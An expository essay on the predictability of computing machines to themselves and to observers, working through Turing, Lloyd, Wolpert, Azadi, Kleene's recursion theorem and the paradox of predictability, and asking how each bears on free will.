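# The predictability of intelligent machines to themselves and to less intelligent observers, and what it has to do with free will

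## What does it mean for a machine to be predictable?

A machine is predictable to the extent that someone, or another machine, can say in advance what it will do. Philosophers care about this because of a familiar argument that an intelligent machine cannot foresee its own decisions, that less intelligent observers cannot foresee them either, and that free will consists in or depends on this unpredictability. Some of the unpredictability can be proved mathematically, some holds only under special conditions, and some is merely possible. Telling these apart requires a few definitions, most of which we can introduce using a chess program.

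Suppose the program has no random element. In every position it examines all continuations to a depth of six moves, scores the positions at the end by a fixed formula, and plays the move with the best score, taking the earlier one on its list when two are equal. Give it the same position twice and it plays the same move twice. Anyone with a copy can install it on a second computer, enter the position and read off the move, and if the second computer is faster the answer arrives before the original has moved. A novice who sees only the board will guess hardly any of the moves. The program itself, as written, reaches its move only by running the search. It could run the search early, but then it would simply have chosen early. (Programmers do know shortcuts that skip hopeless lines and still find the same move, so "only by running" is a fact about this program and may not be a fact about the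 problem.)

The program is the same in all three cases, and only the predictor changes. Predictability is therefore a relation between a machine and a predictor, so a claim that a machine is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor and the conditions. The conditions that matter most are the predictor's information, its time, its computing power, the accuracy it must reach, and whether it discloses the prediction.

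How predictable a machine is depends most on what the observer knows about it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that anyone who has the full table of a machine's instructions can work out what it will do. Without the table, even a tiny program can be unpredictable to everyone. Turing set up a program on the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and he doubted that a thousand years of observation would be enough in general.

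Time and computing power partly substitute for each other, but a forecast has to come before the event. A copy of the chess program that runs at half speed correctly computes every move, but only after the original has played it.

Whether a machine is predictable depends partly on how accurate the forecast must be. Turing's example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers and would often get a single answer wrong, but it could reproduce their spread. Asked for the value of π, the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

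It matters whether a system is told the forecast of its behavior, because some systems react to forecasts. The chess program can't react to a forecast on a slip of paper, because it has no input for one. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers 2009) imagines a voter in a referendum who finds out how a predictor expects him to vote and does the opposite. An engineer could program a computer to do the same with one line of code.

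### Determinism and Laplace's intelligence

Determinism is the thesis that the present state of a system and the laws governing it fix every later state. Rummens and Cuypers write it as an equation,

$$U_t = f_L(U_0),$$

where $U_0$ is the state of the universe at some starting time, $U_t$ its state at any later time, and $f_L$ a law-like function that gives exactly one later state for each starting state. No predictor appears in the equation. The encyclopedia article *Determinism and Indeterminism* calls the core condition "unique evolution" and treats predictability as neither necessary nor sufficient for a deterministic law.

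People confuse determinism with predictability largely because of a passage by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces acting in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, in the translation printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace gave it total information, unlimited computing power and exact answers, and he gave it no role in the events it foresees.

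A system is externally predictable if it can be predicted by something outside its world that does not affect it. It has embedded predictability if it can be predicted by something in the same world, which may affect what it predicts. Every actual predictor of a machine, including the machine itself, is embedded. Rummens and Cuypers hold that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability, however much computing power the embedded predictor has.

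The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and denies any logical connection between determinism and predictability by finite predictors inside the world. A chaotic system can obey deterministic laws and still be unpredictable to every finite observer, because tiny errors in measuring its present state grow into large errors later. A system can also be highly predictable without being deterministic. If the chess program rolled a die only to choose between moves with equal scores, someone with the copy would still predict most of the game.

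The kind of prediction Laplace imagined is more feasible for computers than for the physical world. Turing observed that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He contrasted this with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Changing a single digit in a computer's memory can alter everything that follows, but an observer can know that digit exactly, which nobody can do for the position of an electron. So when a digital machine with no random element is unpredictable, it is usually because the predictor lacks the program, the data or the time, or faces a logical obstacle, and seldom because of small measurement errors.

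### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that determines what a machine does next, given its current state and input. Turing's toy example was a wheel with three positions that clicks forward once a second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp that lights when the wheel is in the third position. Two short tables describe the machine completely, and an observer who knows the wheel's position and when the lever will hold it can predict the lamp indefinitely. Predicting a machine far ahead therefore requires predicting its inputs too. Someone with a copy of the chess program can foresee each of its replies, but can't foresee the whole game without also foreseeing the opponent's moves. Computers also have far more states than the wheel, which has three. The Manchester machine of 1950 had about $2^{165{,}000}$.

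A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols, one at a time, on a tape that never runs out. Turing devised it in 1936 by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating. Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied Turing's remarks on free will, notes that even the clerk in this analysis is deterministic, because the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind" together fix the next step.

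A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, step by step, when the other machine's table is written on its tape. Ordinary computers can do the same within the limits of their memory, which is why a copy of the chess program can run on a second computer. A universal machine can therefore predict what any program will do, but it does this by running the program, so if the program never finishes, the prediction doesn't either.

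The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will ever stop on any given input. No such method exists. In 1950, Turing restated a close relative of this result as a question put to one machine about another: "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" For any machine questioned this way, there is a suitably related machine about which it must answer wrongly or never answer. Turing added that a different machine may answer the same question correctly. The result does not apply to the chess program, because its search ends after a known number of steps and anyone with enough patience can run it to see what it does.

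### Four claims that sound alike

Arguments about unpredictable machines often begin with one of the following claims and end with another.

1. Every predictor misses some decision.
2. There is some decision that every predictor misses.
3. This machine is unpredictable to this observer.
4. Someone could build a machine that is unpredictable.

$M(P,D)$ means that predictor $P$ misses decision $D$. The claim that every predictor misses some decision is then $\forall P\,\exists D\; M(P,D)$, and the claim that every predictor misses the same decision is $\exists D\,\forall P\; M(P,D)$. The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse. In an exam, for example, every candidate may get some question wrong without there being a question that everyone gets wrong.

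Turing's theorem supports $\forall P\,\exists D$: for every predictor $P$ there is a machine $D$ that it cannot predict, though another predictor may succeed. It is much harder to establish $\exists D\,\forall P$, that some single machine defeats every predictor. Suppose a machine will decide either yes or no, and never learns what anyone forecast. Then a predictor that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right. The objection that a lucky guess is not a prediction seems fair, but it changes the claim to one about justified prediction, and "justified" then has to be defined. Rummens and Cuypers do identify a single event that no predictor can forecast correctly, whatever its computing power, but their example depends on disclosing the forecast to a voter, who then does the opposite.

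Where a proof backs either of these claims, it is necessarily true, and no future improvement in computers will produce the missing predictor. But the result holds only under the proof's assumptions, such as that the method must handle all programs or that the forecast always reaches its subject. It does not show that a particular decision a machine will make tomorrow is unpredictable.

A machine's unpredictability to a given observer is contingent. The novice who cannot foresee the chess program's moves today could buy a copy and use it to predict them. The claim that someone could build an unpredictable machine asserts only a possibility, and it could be true even if every existing machine were predictable. Concluding from it that an intelligent machine must be unpredictable requires a further premise linking intelligence to the unpredictable design.

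### Free will: the terms of the dispute

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true. Its defenders look for freedom in how an action comes about. Proudfoot lists the usual conditions: the action comes from the agent's own internal states, or from reflection on those states, or nothing impedes it, or the agent responds to reasons. None of these conditions involves a predictor. Some philosophers have nonetheless used proofs of unpredictability to support compatibilism. Syrakos (2024) rejects this use of the proofs in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*.

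Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Incompatibilists disagree about whether anyone is free. Libertarians about free will hold that people are free and determinism is false, while other incompatibilists deny free will. Incompatibilists worry that, if determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail what a man will take from his fridge tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a man to a marionette, and remarks that it makes no difference whether any demon can or does predict him, because what alarms us is that his actions are controlled. The philosopher Karl Popper gave prediction a larger role. According to Takacs, he thought the indeterminacy revealed by limits on self-prediction was necessary but not sufficient for free will.

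Alternative possibilities are the different actions genuinely open to an agent when it chooses, but philosophers disagree about what "genuinely open" means. The chess program may have thirty legal moves, and it would play a different one if its scoring formula were different. Many compatibilists think that "could have done otherwise" means something conditional like this. Incompatibilists usually require that a different action be possible even with exactly the same past and laws of nature.

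An agent has control when its actions are its own doing and not things that happen to it. An agent can have alternative possibilities without having control. Turing wrote that people sometimes say a computer has free will if it uses a die or something like it to choose, "though I would not use this phrase myself". Proudfoot explains his reluctance well. A machine with a roulette wheel inside could have behaved differently, but only because the wheel could have stopped elsewhere, and this gives the machine no control over what it does. An observer also can't normally distinguish such a machine from a fully deterministic one that takes its choices from the digits of π.

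### Lovelace's objection and Turing's surprises

The connection between machines, prediction and freedom is older than electronic computers. In October 1843, Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article by the engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage, in which she said that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

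Her sentence is about where results come from, but Turing moved the discussion to prediction. In 1950 he suggested that a better variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him all the time. He did his calculations in a hurry, assumed that the voltages at two points were the same, forgot the assumption, and was astonished when the experiment came out differently. He expected a critic to object that the surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

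Turing's diagnosis of the mistake holds up better than the rest of his reply. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, whoever wrote a chess program would know every game it could play. It is false, so a person can write every instruction in a program and still not know what it will do.

Turing's surprises show that certain machines were unpredictable to one hurried observer, who could have avoided many of the surprises by calculating more carefully. It is less clear whether the surprises answer Lovelace. In a 1951 broadcast that Proudfoot quotes, Turing said he would be inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated. The word "interesting" matters a good deal, since a faulty valve can also produce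 results that nobody anticipated.

Turing suggested in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan in it, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people may therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has worked out the rules it follows. Proudfoot reads this as a claim that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, which means that it applies partly because of how observers react, as colour concepts arguably do.

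Turing illustrated this with a chess experiment. One person operates a "paper machine", following written rules by hand to produce the moves. A weak player in another room plays either this operator or another weak player, and tries to tell which. Turing reported that he had done a less tidy version himself, and that the player may find it quite difficult to tell.

If Turing was right, people stop calling a machine intelligent once they know its rules, so the claim that intelligent machines are unpredictable is partly about how people use the word "intelligent". It can't be only about that, because skill at a task does not depend on what onlookers know. A chess program wins as many games after an onlooker learns its rules as it did before. Not knowing the rules also doesn't always make a machine unpredictable. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely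 ignorant of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behavior to some extent.

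## Can a machine compute its own decision before it decides?

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) gives two proofs that a machine cannot, in general, compute its own decision before it decides. The first adapts Turing's proof about the halting problem and sets no limit on how long a decision may take. The second imposes a deadline, because real decisions usually have one and the halting problem does not arise under a deadline.

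Lloyd defines a "decider" as anything that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and gives the decision. He considers only yes-or-no decisions. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws, so every decider corresponds to some program. Programs are finite texts, so we can list them all and number them. Decider number $d$, given question number $k$, produces $d(k)=1$ for yes or $d(k)=0$ for no, or runs forever without deciding.

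### Lloyd's proof from the halting problem

A perfect general predictor would be a program that accepts any decider and any question, always finishes, and computes

$$f(d,k)=\begin{cases} d(k) & \text{if decider } d \text{ reaches a decision on question } k,\\ F & \text{if it never does,}\end{cases}$$

where $F$ stands for "fail". Lloyd rules this out with a diagonal argument, which is a proof that a general method fails, made by building a case that does the opposite of whatever the method says about it.

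Suppose we have the predictor. We can use it to build a new decider, $g$. Given a number $k$, $g$ runs the predictor on the pair $(k,k)$ to predict what decider $k$ answers when its question is its own number. If the predictor outputs yes, $g$ answers no. If the predictor outputs no or $F$, $g$ answers yes. A table of invented answers shows the effect.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
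|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **never** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **no** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | never | **yes** |
| Decider $g$ | no | yes | yes | no |

The bottom row differs from each row above it where that row crosses the diagonal. But $g$ is a program, so it has a number and its own row in the full table. When $g$ receives its own number, the predictor predicts $g$'s answer, and $g$ then gives a different one. The predictor is wrong about $g$, so it isn't perfect.

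$g$ computes the prediction itself, using a copy of the predictor inside it. A programmer could repair the predictor by adding a line with the right answer for $g$, but the repaired program is a new predictor, and the same recipe produces a new $g$ on which it fails. Lloyd adds that tolerating some errors doesn't remove the problem, because any given method must still fail some fraction of the time, although better methods can fail less and less often.

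The proof requires unlimited time and memory, and Lloyd concedes that this makes it doubtful how well it applies to real decisions. He gives the example of a dog deciding whether to flee. If the dog hasn't fled by a certain moment, it has to fight, so failing to decide by then counts as deciding not to flee. A predictor that watches a simulation of the dog until the deadline will always get the right answer, so every decision with a deadline is computable. The remaining question is whether the predictor can finish before the dog decides.

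### Lloyd's proof with a deadline

Lloyd gives each decider a deadline of $T(|d|+|k|)$ steps, where $|d|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths in bits of its program and its question, and $T$ is some increasing function. The decision $d_T(k)$ equals $d(k)$ if the decider answers in time, and 0 if it doesn't.

Now suppose that a general predictor computes $f(d,k)=d_T(k)$ correctly for every decider and question, and always finishes within the same deadline. Define a decider by

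$$g(k)=\text{NOT } f(k,k).$$

For example, let $T(n)=n^2$ and let the program for $g$ be 1,000 bits long. When $g$ receives its own text as the question, the two lengths add up to 2,000 bits, so the deadline is 4,000,000 steps. By assumption, the predictor inside $g$ finishes by then. If it outputs yes, $g$ answers no, and vice versa. The prediction is false either way, so no general predictor can always be right and always meet the deadline.

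Lloyd says that $g$ is "clearly" as fast as the predictor, but $g$ also needs steps to copy the question and reverse the answer. If the predictor uses all 4,000,000 steps, $g$ finishes slightly late, its answer counts as No, and a prediction of No is correct. Hartmanis and Stearns showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* that allowing a Turing machine any constant multiple of its time, such as twice or ten times as much, doesn't enlarge the set of things it can compute. We can therefore rebuild the predictor to run in half the time, which leaves time for the extra steps as long as $T$ grows fast enough compared with the length of the input.

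### What the time hierarchy theorem says

Lloyd's second proof is an application of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Informally, Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. The exact statement concerns functions $t(n)$ that are time-constructible, which means that some machine can count off exactly $t(n)$ steps when its input has length $n$. Write $\mathrm{DTIME}(t(n))$ for the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic Turing machine with several tapes can solve in a time at most proportional to $t(n)$. Then

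$$\mathrm{DTIME}\big(o(t(n))\big)\subsetneq \mathrm{DTIME}\big(t(n)\log t(n)\big),$$

where $o(t(n))$ means any amount of time that grows strictly more slowly than $t(n)$. In words, some problem is solvable in time $t(n)\log t(n)$ that no machine can solve in substantially less than $t(n)$.

The factor $\log t(n)$ is the overhead of simulation, which arises because a general simulator has to look up each instruction of the program it runs and count the steps. Lloyd quotes the original 1965 bound, in which the contrary decider needs on the order of $T^2$ steps, but in 1966 F. C. Hennie and Stearns found a more efficient simulation that reduced the overhead to a logarithmic factor. For a deadline of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from a trillion to about twenty million. On some other models of a computer, the overhead is only a constant factor.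 A general predictor therefore exists and is only moderately slower than the deciders it predicts.

Lloyd's wording is often stronger than this. He requires only that $T$ be increasing, but some increasing functions are uncomputable, and with one of those a predictor could not work out when the deadline falls. That is easy to fix, but it is harder to defend his claim that predicting our decisions takes "on average" at least as much computation as we do to make them. The diagonal argument doesn't involve averages. For each predictor, it constructs a decider on which that predictor fails, and nobody may ever meet that decider. If most of the deciders in a town always say yes, a predictor that checks for this case can be faster than the townspeople on average and still fail on $g$.

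Lloyd also writes, "You can't short cut the decision making process." This claim covers every decider and every method, including methods tailored to one decider, but his proof supports only the claim that for every general method there is a decider on which it is wrong or late ($\forall P\,\exists D$). Lloyd gives a counterexample to the broader claim in an appendix. At lunch in a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, presumably without simulating his brain.

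The theorem also sets no limit on speed in seconds, because it is about the number of steps. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and tells the person their decision before they finish deliberating. This is consistent with his proof, because the simulation could take ten times as many steps as the brain and still finish first if each step took a hundredth of the time.

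### Machines that can foresee their own decisions

The proofs don't settle whether a particular machine can foresee its own decisions, and machines that can are easy to design. For example, a machine that answers yes to every question can have a routine that immediately prints "yes" when someone asks for a forecast. Another machine might answer a thousand questions from a stored table, but only after a long check of its hardware. Its forecasting routine can skip the check and read the table.

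A machine might work out its answer by step 10, store it, and act on it at step 1,000, perhaps because a motor has to warm up. At step 11 it can read the stored answer and correctly announce what it will do 989 steps later. One could reasonably say that the machine has already decided by step 10, so it is reporting a decision rather than forecasting one. But then the claim "no machine can foresee its decision" depends on when we say the machine decides. If we always say it decides when it first has the answer, the claim is true by definition.

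The objection doesn't apply to a machine that has a shortcut to its own decision. Suppose a machine decides by adding up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one at a time, and answering yes if the total is even. For $n=1{,}000$ this takes about a thousand additions. A second routine in the machine uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$, gets 500,500 in three operations, and predicts yes when the main routine has barely started. An engineer would probably remove the slow routine, but a machine with both is logically possible.

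Lloyd restricts two of his conclusions to universal deciders, which can simulate any other decider, and he would count a thermostat as too simple to model itself. Universality matters less than it might seem, because a universal computer can run all the programs just described. But a method that predicted everything a single universal machine would do, on every possible input, would solve the halting problem. So Lloyd is right that a universal decider can't answer every question about its own future behaviour, though the questions it can't answer might all concern inputs it never receives.

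Lloyd also concludes that a universal decider with a deadline takes longer to simulate its decision process than to go through it. This holds for step-by-step simulation, because every simulated step takes at least one real step, but not for the adding machine, which predicts its decision without simulating anything. Lloyd bases a four-question test for the belief that one has free will on both conclusions, so the test has the same limits.

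### Why self-description is not the obstacle

People sometimes give a different reason why a machine can't predict itself. To do so it would need a complete description of itself, the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. This is a mistake. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, now called the recursion theorem, that implies a program can always have access to its own full text. Let $Q(x,y)$ be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program $x$ and some further input $y$. Then there is a program $e$ such that, for every $y$,

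$$e(y)=Q(e,y).$$

We can write a program that does with its own text anything a program can do with another program's text.

The trick is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as data. Here is a version in English:

*Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. There is no infinite regress, because the quoted words only have to be enough to reconstruct the full text, not contain a copy of it. Programmers write programs that print their own text in this way, called quines, for fun.

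Let $Q(x,y)$ be the procedure "simulate program $x$ on input $y$ and output the opposite of its answer". By Kleene's theorem, there is a program $e$ that applies this procedure to itself. It simulates itself, the simulated copy does the same, and so on, so the program never produces an answer and no contradiction arises. The program has a complete and accurate description of itself, so the difficulty lies in getting from that description to the answer.

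Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, takes this as far as it will go. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers a universe whose future is computable and which contains a computer that can run any program. Using Kleene's theorem he proves that for any interval $\Delta t$ there is a program that makes the computer calculate the complete state of the universe at time $\Delta t$, including the state of the computer itself. But the calculation always finishes later than $\Delta t$. If it finished at $\Delta t$ exactly, the computer's state $n$ at that moment would have to be a record of both the state $w$ of everything else and of $n$:

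$$n=\langle w,n\rangle.$$

The record on the right is longer than $n$, so the equation has no solution, and a similar argument excludes earlier times.

Wolpert points out that some of these self-simulations are rather trivial. The computer can count until $\Delta t$, record its state, and then work out what its surroundings were at that moment. More importantly for self-prediction, the delay arises because the computer has to write down its entire state. A yes-or-no decision takes only one bit, which a machine can easily store before the decision is due.

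### Computational irreducibility

Lloyd's slogan about shortcuts would be true of a machine if no method could reach the machine's decision in fewer steps than the machine itself takes. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step, an idea usually associated with the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, adds that this should hold for almost all inputs, so a process can still be irreducible if a few inputs allow a shortcut.

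Repeated squaring looks like such a process. Suppose we start with 2 and square five times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The first two results are 4 and 16. Squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves 25. Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves 4. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so there is no obvious way to skip ahead to the fifth.

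Someone who knows that $77=7\times 11$ can skip ahead. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power $2^5=32$. A theorem of Fermat's implies that $2^6$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 7 and that $2^{10}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11. Since 30 is a multiple of both 6 and 10, $2^{30}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 77. Hence

$$2^{32}=2^{30}\times 2^2\equiv 1\times 4=4 \pmod{77}.$$

The exponent 32 has reduced to 2, and 2 squared is 4. The saving is small for five squarings and enormous for a million. The exponent $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ leaves remainder 16 on division by 30, and $2^{16}$ leaves remainder 9 on division by 77, so the answer is 9. (With a number as small as 77 there is also a cruder shortcut, because the results repeat after every fourth squaring and anyone can notice the pattern. With very large numbers the cycle can be far too long to find this way.)

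Cryptographers use the same calculation in time-lock puzzles. The maker of a puzzle multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and asks for the result of repeated squarings that would take years to carry out. The maker can use the primes to compute the answer in moments. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers would barely help. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, and a fast method for factoring large numbers would provide one.

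Whether a computation is irreducible therefore depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose that a machine decides yes or no according to whether the answer to such a puzzle is even. The machine has to compute for years to reach its decision, but the manufacturer, who kept the puzzle's two primes, wrote the decision down before shipping the machine. A fast program always exists for a fixed puzzle, because the primes can be written into the program. It is therefore strictly false that this machine has no faster program, even if nobody alive can write one. It may be true that no single fast method works for all puzzles of this kind, but that is again a claim about general methods.

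### Wolpert's theorem about physical computers

The results so far depend on counting steps or on Turing machines. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* uses neither. He starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. A computer's input divides these histories into groups, one for each possible input. Its output, which consists of a question and an answer, also divides them, with one group for each possible output. Computer A can predict computer B if, for every yes-or-no question about B's answer, some input to A guarantees a correct reply. Wolpert calls two computers distinguishable if every combination of their inputs occurs in some possible history.

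Wolpert proves that two distinguishable computers can't each predict the other. Suppose computer A, which outputs a bit $a$, is asked what B's bit will be, and computer B, which outputs a bit $b$, is asked for the opposite of A's bit. A is right only if $a=b$, and B is right only if $b=\text{NOT } a$, so they can't both be right. Because the computers are distinguishable, meaning that their inputs can vary independently, there is a possible history in which both receive these questions at once.

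This argument holds even for computers that are infinitely fast or can solve the halting problem, and for pairs that have no contact after they start. It holds even if someone includes the correct answer in a computer's input. But it shows only that two computers can't both predict each other. Wolpert constructs pairs in which one computer predicts the other perfectly. He calls a computer that can predict all the others in a set a "god computer", and shows that a set contains at most one if any two of its members are distinguishable.

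If we make an exact copy of a computer and can set the two computers' inputs independently, neither can predict the other, since whatever one could do the other could do too. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, because no computer inside the universe can reliably predict every other system in advance if the universe has room for another computer like it. He sometimes also claims that on certain questions such a computer's output never equals the correct answer, but his definitions don't support this. Under them, a computer fails to predict something if no input guarantees a correct answer. For each input there is then some possible history in which the answer is wrong, but it may be right in all the others. Wolpert leaves the probability of error for future work.

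In the companion paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, Wolpert proves that "no physical computer is predictable to itself." One yes-or-no question about a computer's answer is whether that same answer will be no. If the computer answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes.

This limit is absolute but narrow. If the computer is asked "Will your answer to this question be yes?", either reply is correct. It must get only the reversed question wrong, because its prediction is the same output it is predicting. The adding machine predicts the later output of a separate routine, so the theorem does not stop it from being right every time.

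### Does autonomy imply unpredictability?

None of these results connects unpredictability with being an agent. Azadi tries to connect the two with a theorem that autonomy implies undecidability, meaning that for any autonomous agent, there is some question about its future behaviour that no general method can answer. If the theorem were true, all autonomous agents would be unpredictable in this sense, not only specially built machines.

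Azadi's definition of autonomy has three conditions. The agent has internal states that don't depend only on its immediate input. Its actions come partly from these states, so outside stimuli don't fully determine them. And it can both read from and write to its environment. Azadi correctly says that the definition presupposes no particular computing power, but this is a problem, because it means that a simple, predictable device can be autonomous. A thermostat that waits five minutes after switching off before it will switch on again meets all three conditions. It has an internal state that depends on its history and helps to determine what it does, and it both measures and changes the temperature of the room. Yet anyone with its wiring diagram can work out what it will do in any room whose temperature they can predict.

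To get from this definition to undecidability, Azadi first argues that an autonomous agent must be able to do whatever a universal Turing machine can do. This theorem has an extra condition, that the agent "aims to achieve arbitrary goal states". In the formal version, this becomes the condition that the agent can achieve them, which is different because an agent can aim at a goal without being able to achieve it. An agent that can achieve any goal can complete any computation that a universal machine would complete, so the extra condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

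The proof also has a gap. Azadi matches the states of a universal machine with the agent's internal states, uses the environment as the tape, and then sets the agent's decision rule equal to the universal machine's table of instructions. But the definition only requires an autonomous agent to have some decision rule, so the proof can't assume it has this one. The argument shows that an agent satisfying the definition *could* be universal, given enough internal states and an unlimited environment, but not that every such agent is. The thermostat, for example, satisfies the definition but isn't universal.

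The undecidability is real for universal agents, but it is the halting problem restated. Azadi loads an arbitrary program into the agent's starting state and asks whether the agent will ever reach a halting state. No method answers this correctly for all starting states. For any one starting state the answer is either yes or no, though that doesn't settle whether someone can find it. The same question is undecidable for an ordinary computer with unlimited storage and for many systems that no one would call autonomous.

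Azadi then argues that undecidability leads to irreducibility, so that some of the agent's behaviour can't be found faster than by simulating it. This doesn't follow. A universal machine could be made to pause after every step, for two clock ticks after the first, four after the second, eight after the third and so on. Whether it ever halts would still be undecidable, but a predictor could find its state after a million ticks by working through fewer than twenty steps.

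The formal definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because it uses a program's length when irreducibility depends on running time. Azadi requires the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input to be at least the number of steps the process takes, give or take a constant. But the process's own program produces the output from the input, and its length stays the same however long it runs. So only processes that finish within some fixed number of steps can satisfy the definition, and those are the easiest to predict.

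Elsewhere in the paper, Azadi includes unpredictability in the definitions. A system counts as "operationally closed" only if no algorithm can accurately predict its behaviour over time, and "emergent agency" requires processes that outsiders can't fully predict. Proving that such systems are unpredictable would therefore only repeat the definitions. Azadi concludes that unpredictability is part of being a truly autonomous agent, but also states, following the biologist Johannes Jaeger, that AI systems cannot have genuine agency or autonomy however complex they become. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because Azadi's proof constructs a computer with unlimited storage that reads from and writes to its surroundings, and such a computer meets all three conditions for autonomy.

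## Can a machine be predicted if it is told the prediction?

A box has a red lamp, a green lamp and a button of each colour. At 11:59 a predictor must press the button that matches the lamp it expects to light at noon. If it presses red, the green lamp lights, and if it presses green, the red lamp lights. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a box a counterpredictive device, a machine built to do the opposite of any prediction it is shown about itself. Takács gives a similar example in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, where the predictor fails even though it knows the wiring and all the laws of physics, has as much computing power as it needs, and knows that the device exists only to make it fail.

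This is puzzling if the world is deterministic. The state of the world at 11:00 and the laws of nature then fix which lamp lights at noon, so a predictor that knew both and calculated without error should apparently be right. Let $P$ be the lamp it announces and $A$ the lamp that lights. The prediction is correct if $P=A$, but the wiring ensures that $A=\text{NOT }P$, and neither lamp satisfies both equations. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

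When the predictor presses one button, the other lamp lights, as the laws require, so nothing impossible happens in the box. Syrakos thinks the situation seems paradoxical only because the predictor is instructed to forecast a system while operating it in a way that makes the forecast false. That seems roughly right, but philosophers have drawn much larger conclusions from such cases about brains, choices and even the laws of nature.

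### Popper and MacKay

In 1950 Popper argued that even classical mechanics, the standard example of a deterministic theory, has a kind of indeterminacy, because no physical predictor can foresee everything it will do. One reason he gave was that a predictor can't keep a complete, current description of itself, since making the description changes the predictor. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some questions open, including whether the rules are consistent. Popper argued that a machine can't foresee whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the machine print an error message whenever it is given a mathematical question, and anyone could foresee that message. The reply works, but only because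 the machine no longer tries to answer the questions Popper's argument relies on.

Takács reads Popper as concluding that the whole universe is indeterministic. That conclusion doesn't follow, since the lamp box's predictor fails even if the past determines every flash of the lamps.

Popper also pointed out that a predictor affects what it predicts. To avoid this, it would need what he called a "one-way membrane", which lets information in but no influence out, and no physical object has one. Usually this doesn't matter. The gravitational pull of an astronomer's computer on Jupiter, for example, is far too small to spoil a forecast of the planet's position. But in the lamp box, the forecast alone decides the outcome.

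From 1960, the brain researcher Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choices. Suppose that Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that an observer works out, without disturbing it, that he will choose tea. The observer may well be right, but MacKay asked whether Peter would also be right to believe the forecast. Believing it would change Peter's brain, and the observer made the calculation for a brain without that change. The observer could instead look for a forecast that would come true if Peter believed it. But Peter would not be mistaken to reject that one either, because it describes what he will do only if he believes it. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast that Peter must accept regardless of what he thinks of it, and that his choice is "logically indeterminate" for him until he makes it.

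The argument is strongest for a complete description of Peter's brain, because that description has to differ depending on whether he believes it. It is weaker for a single choice. If Peter likes tea so much that he will choose it whether he believes the forecast, rejects it or never hears it, the forecast is true in every case, and he would be wrong to reject it.

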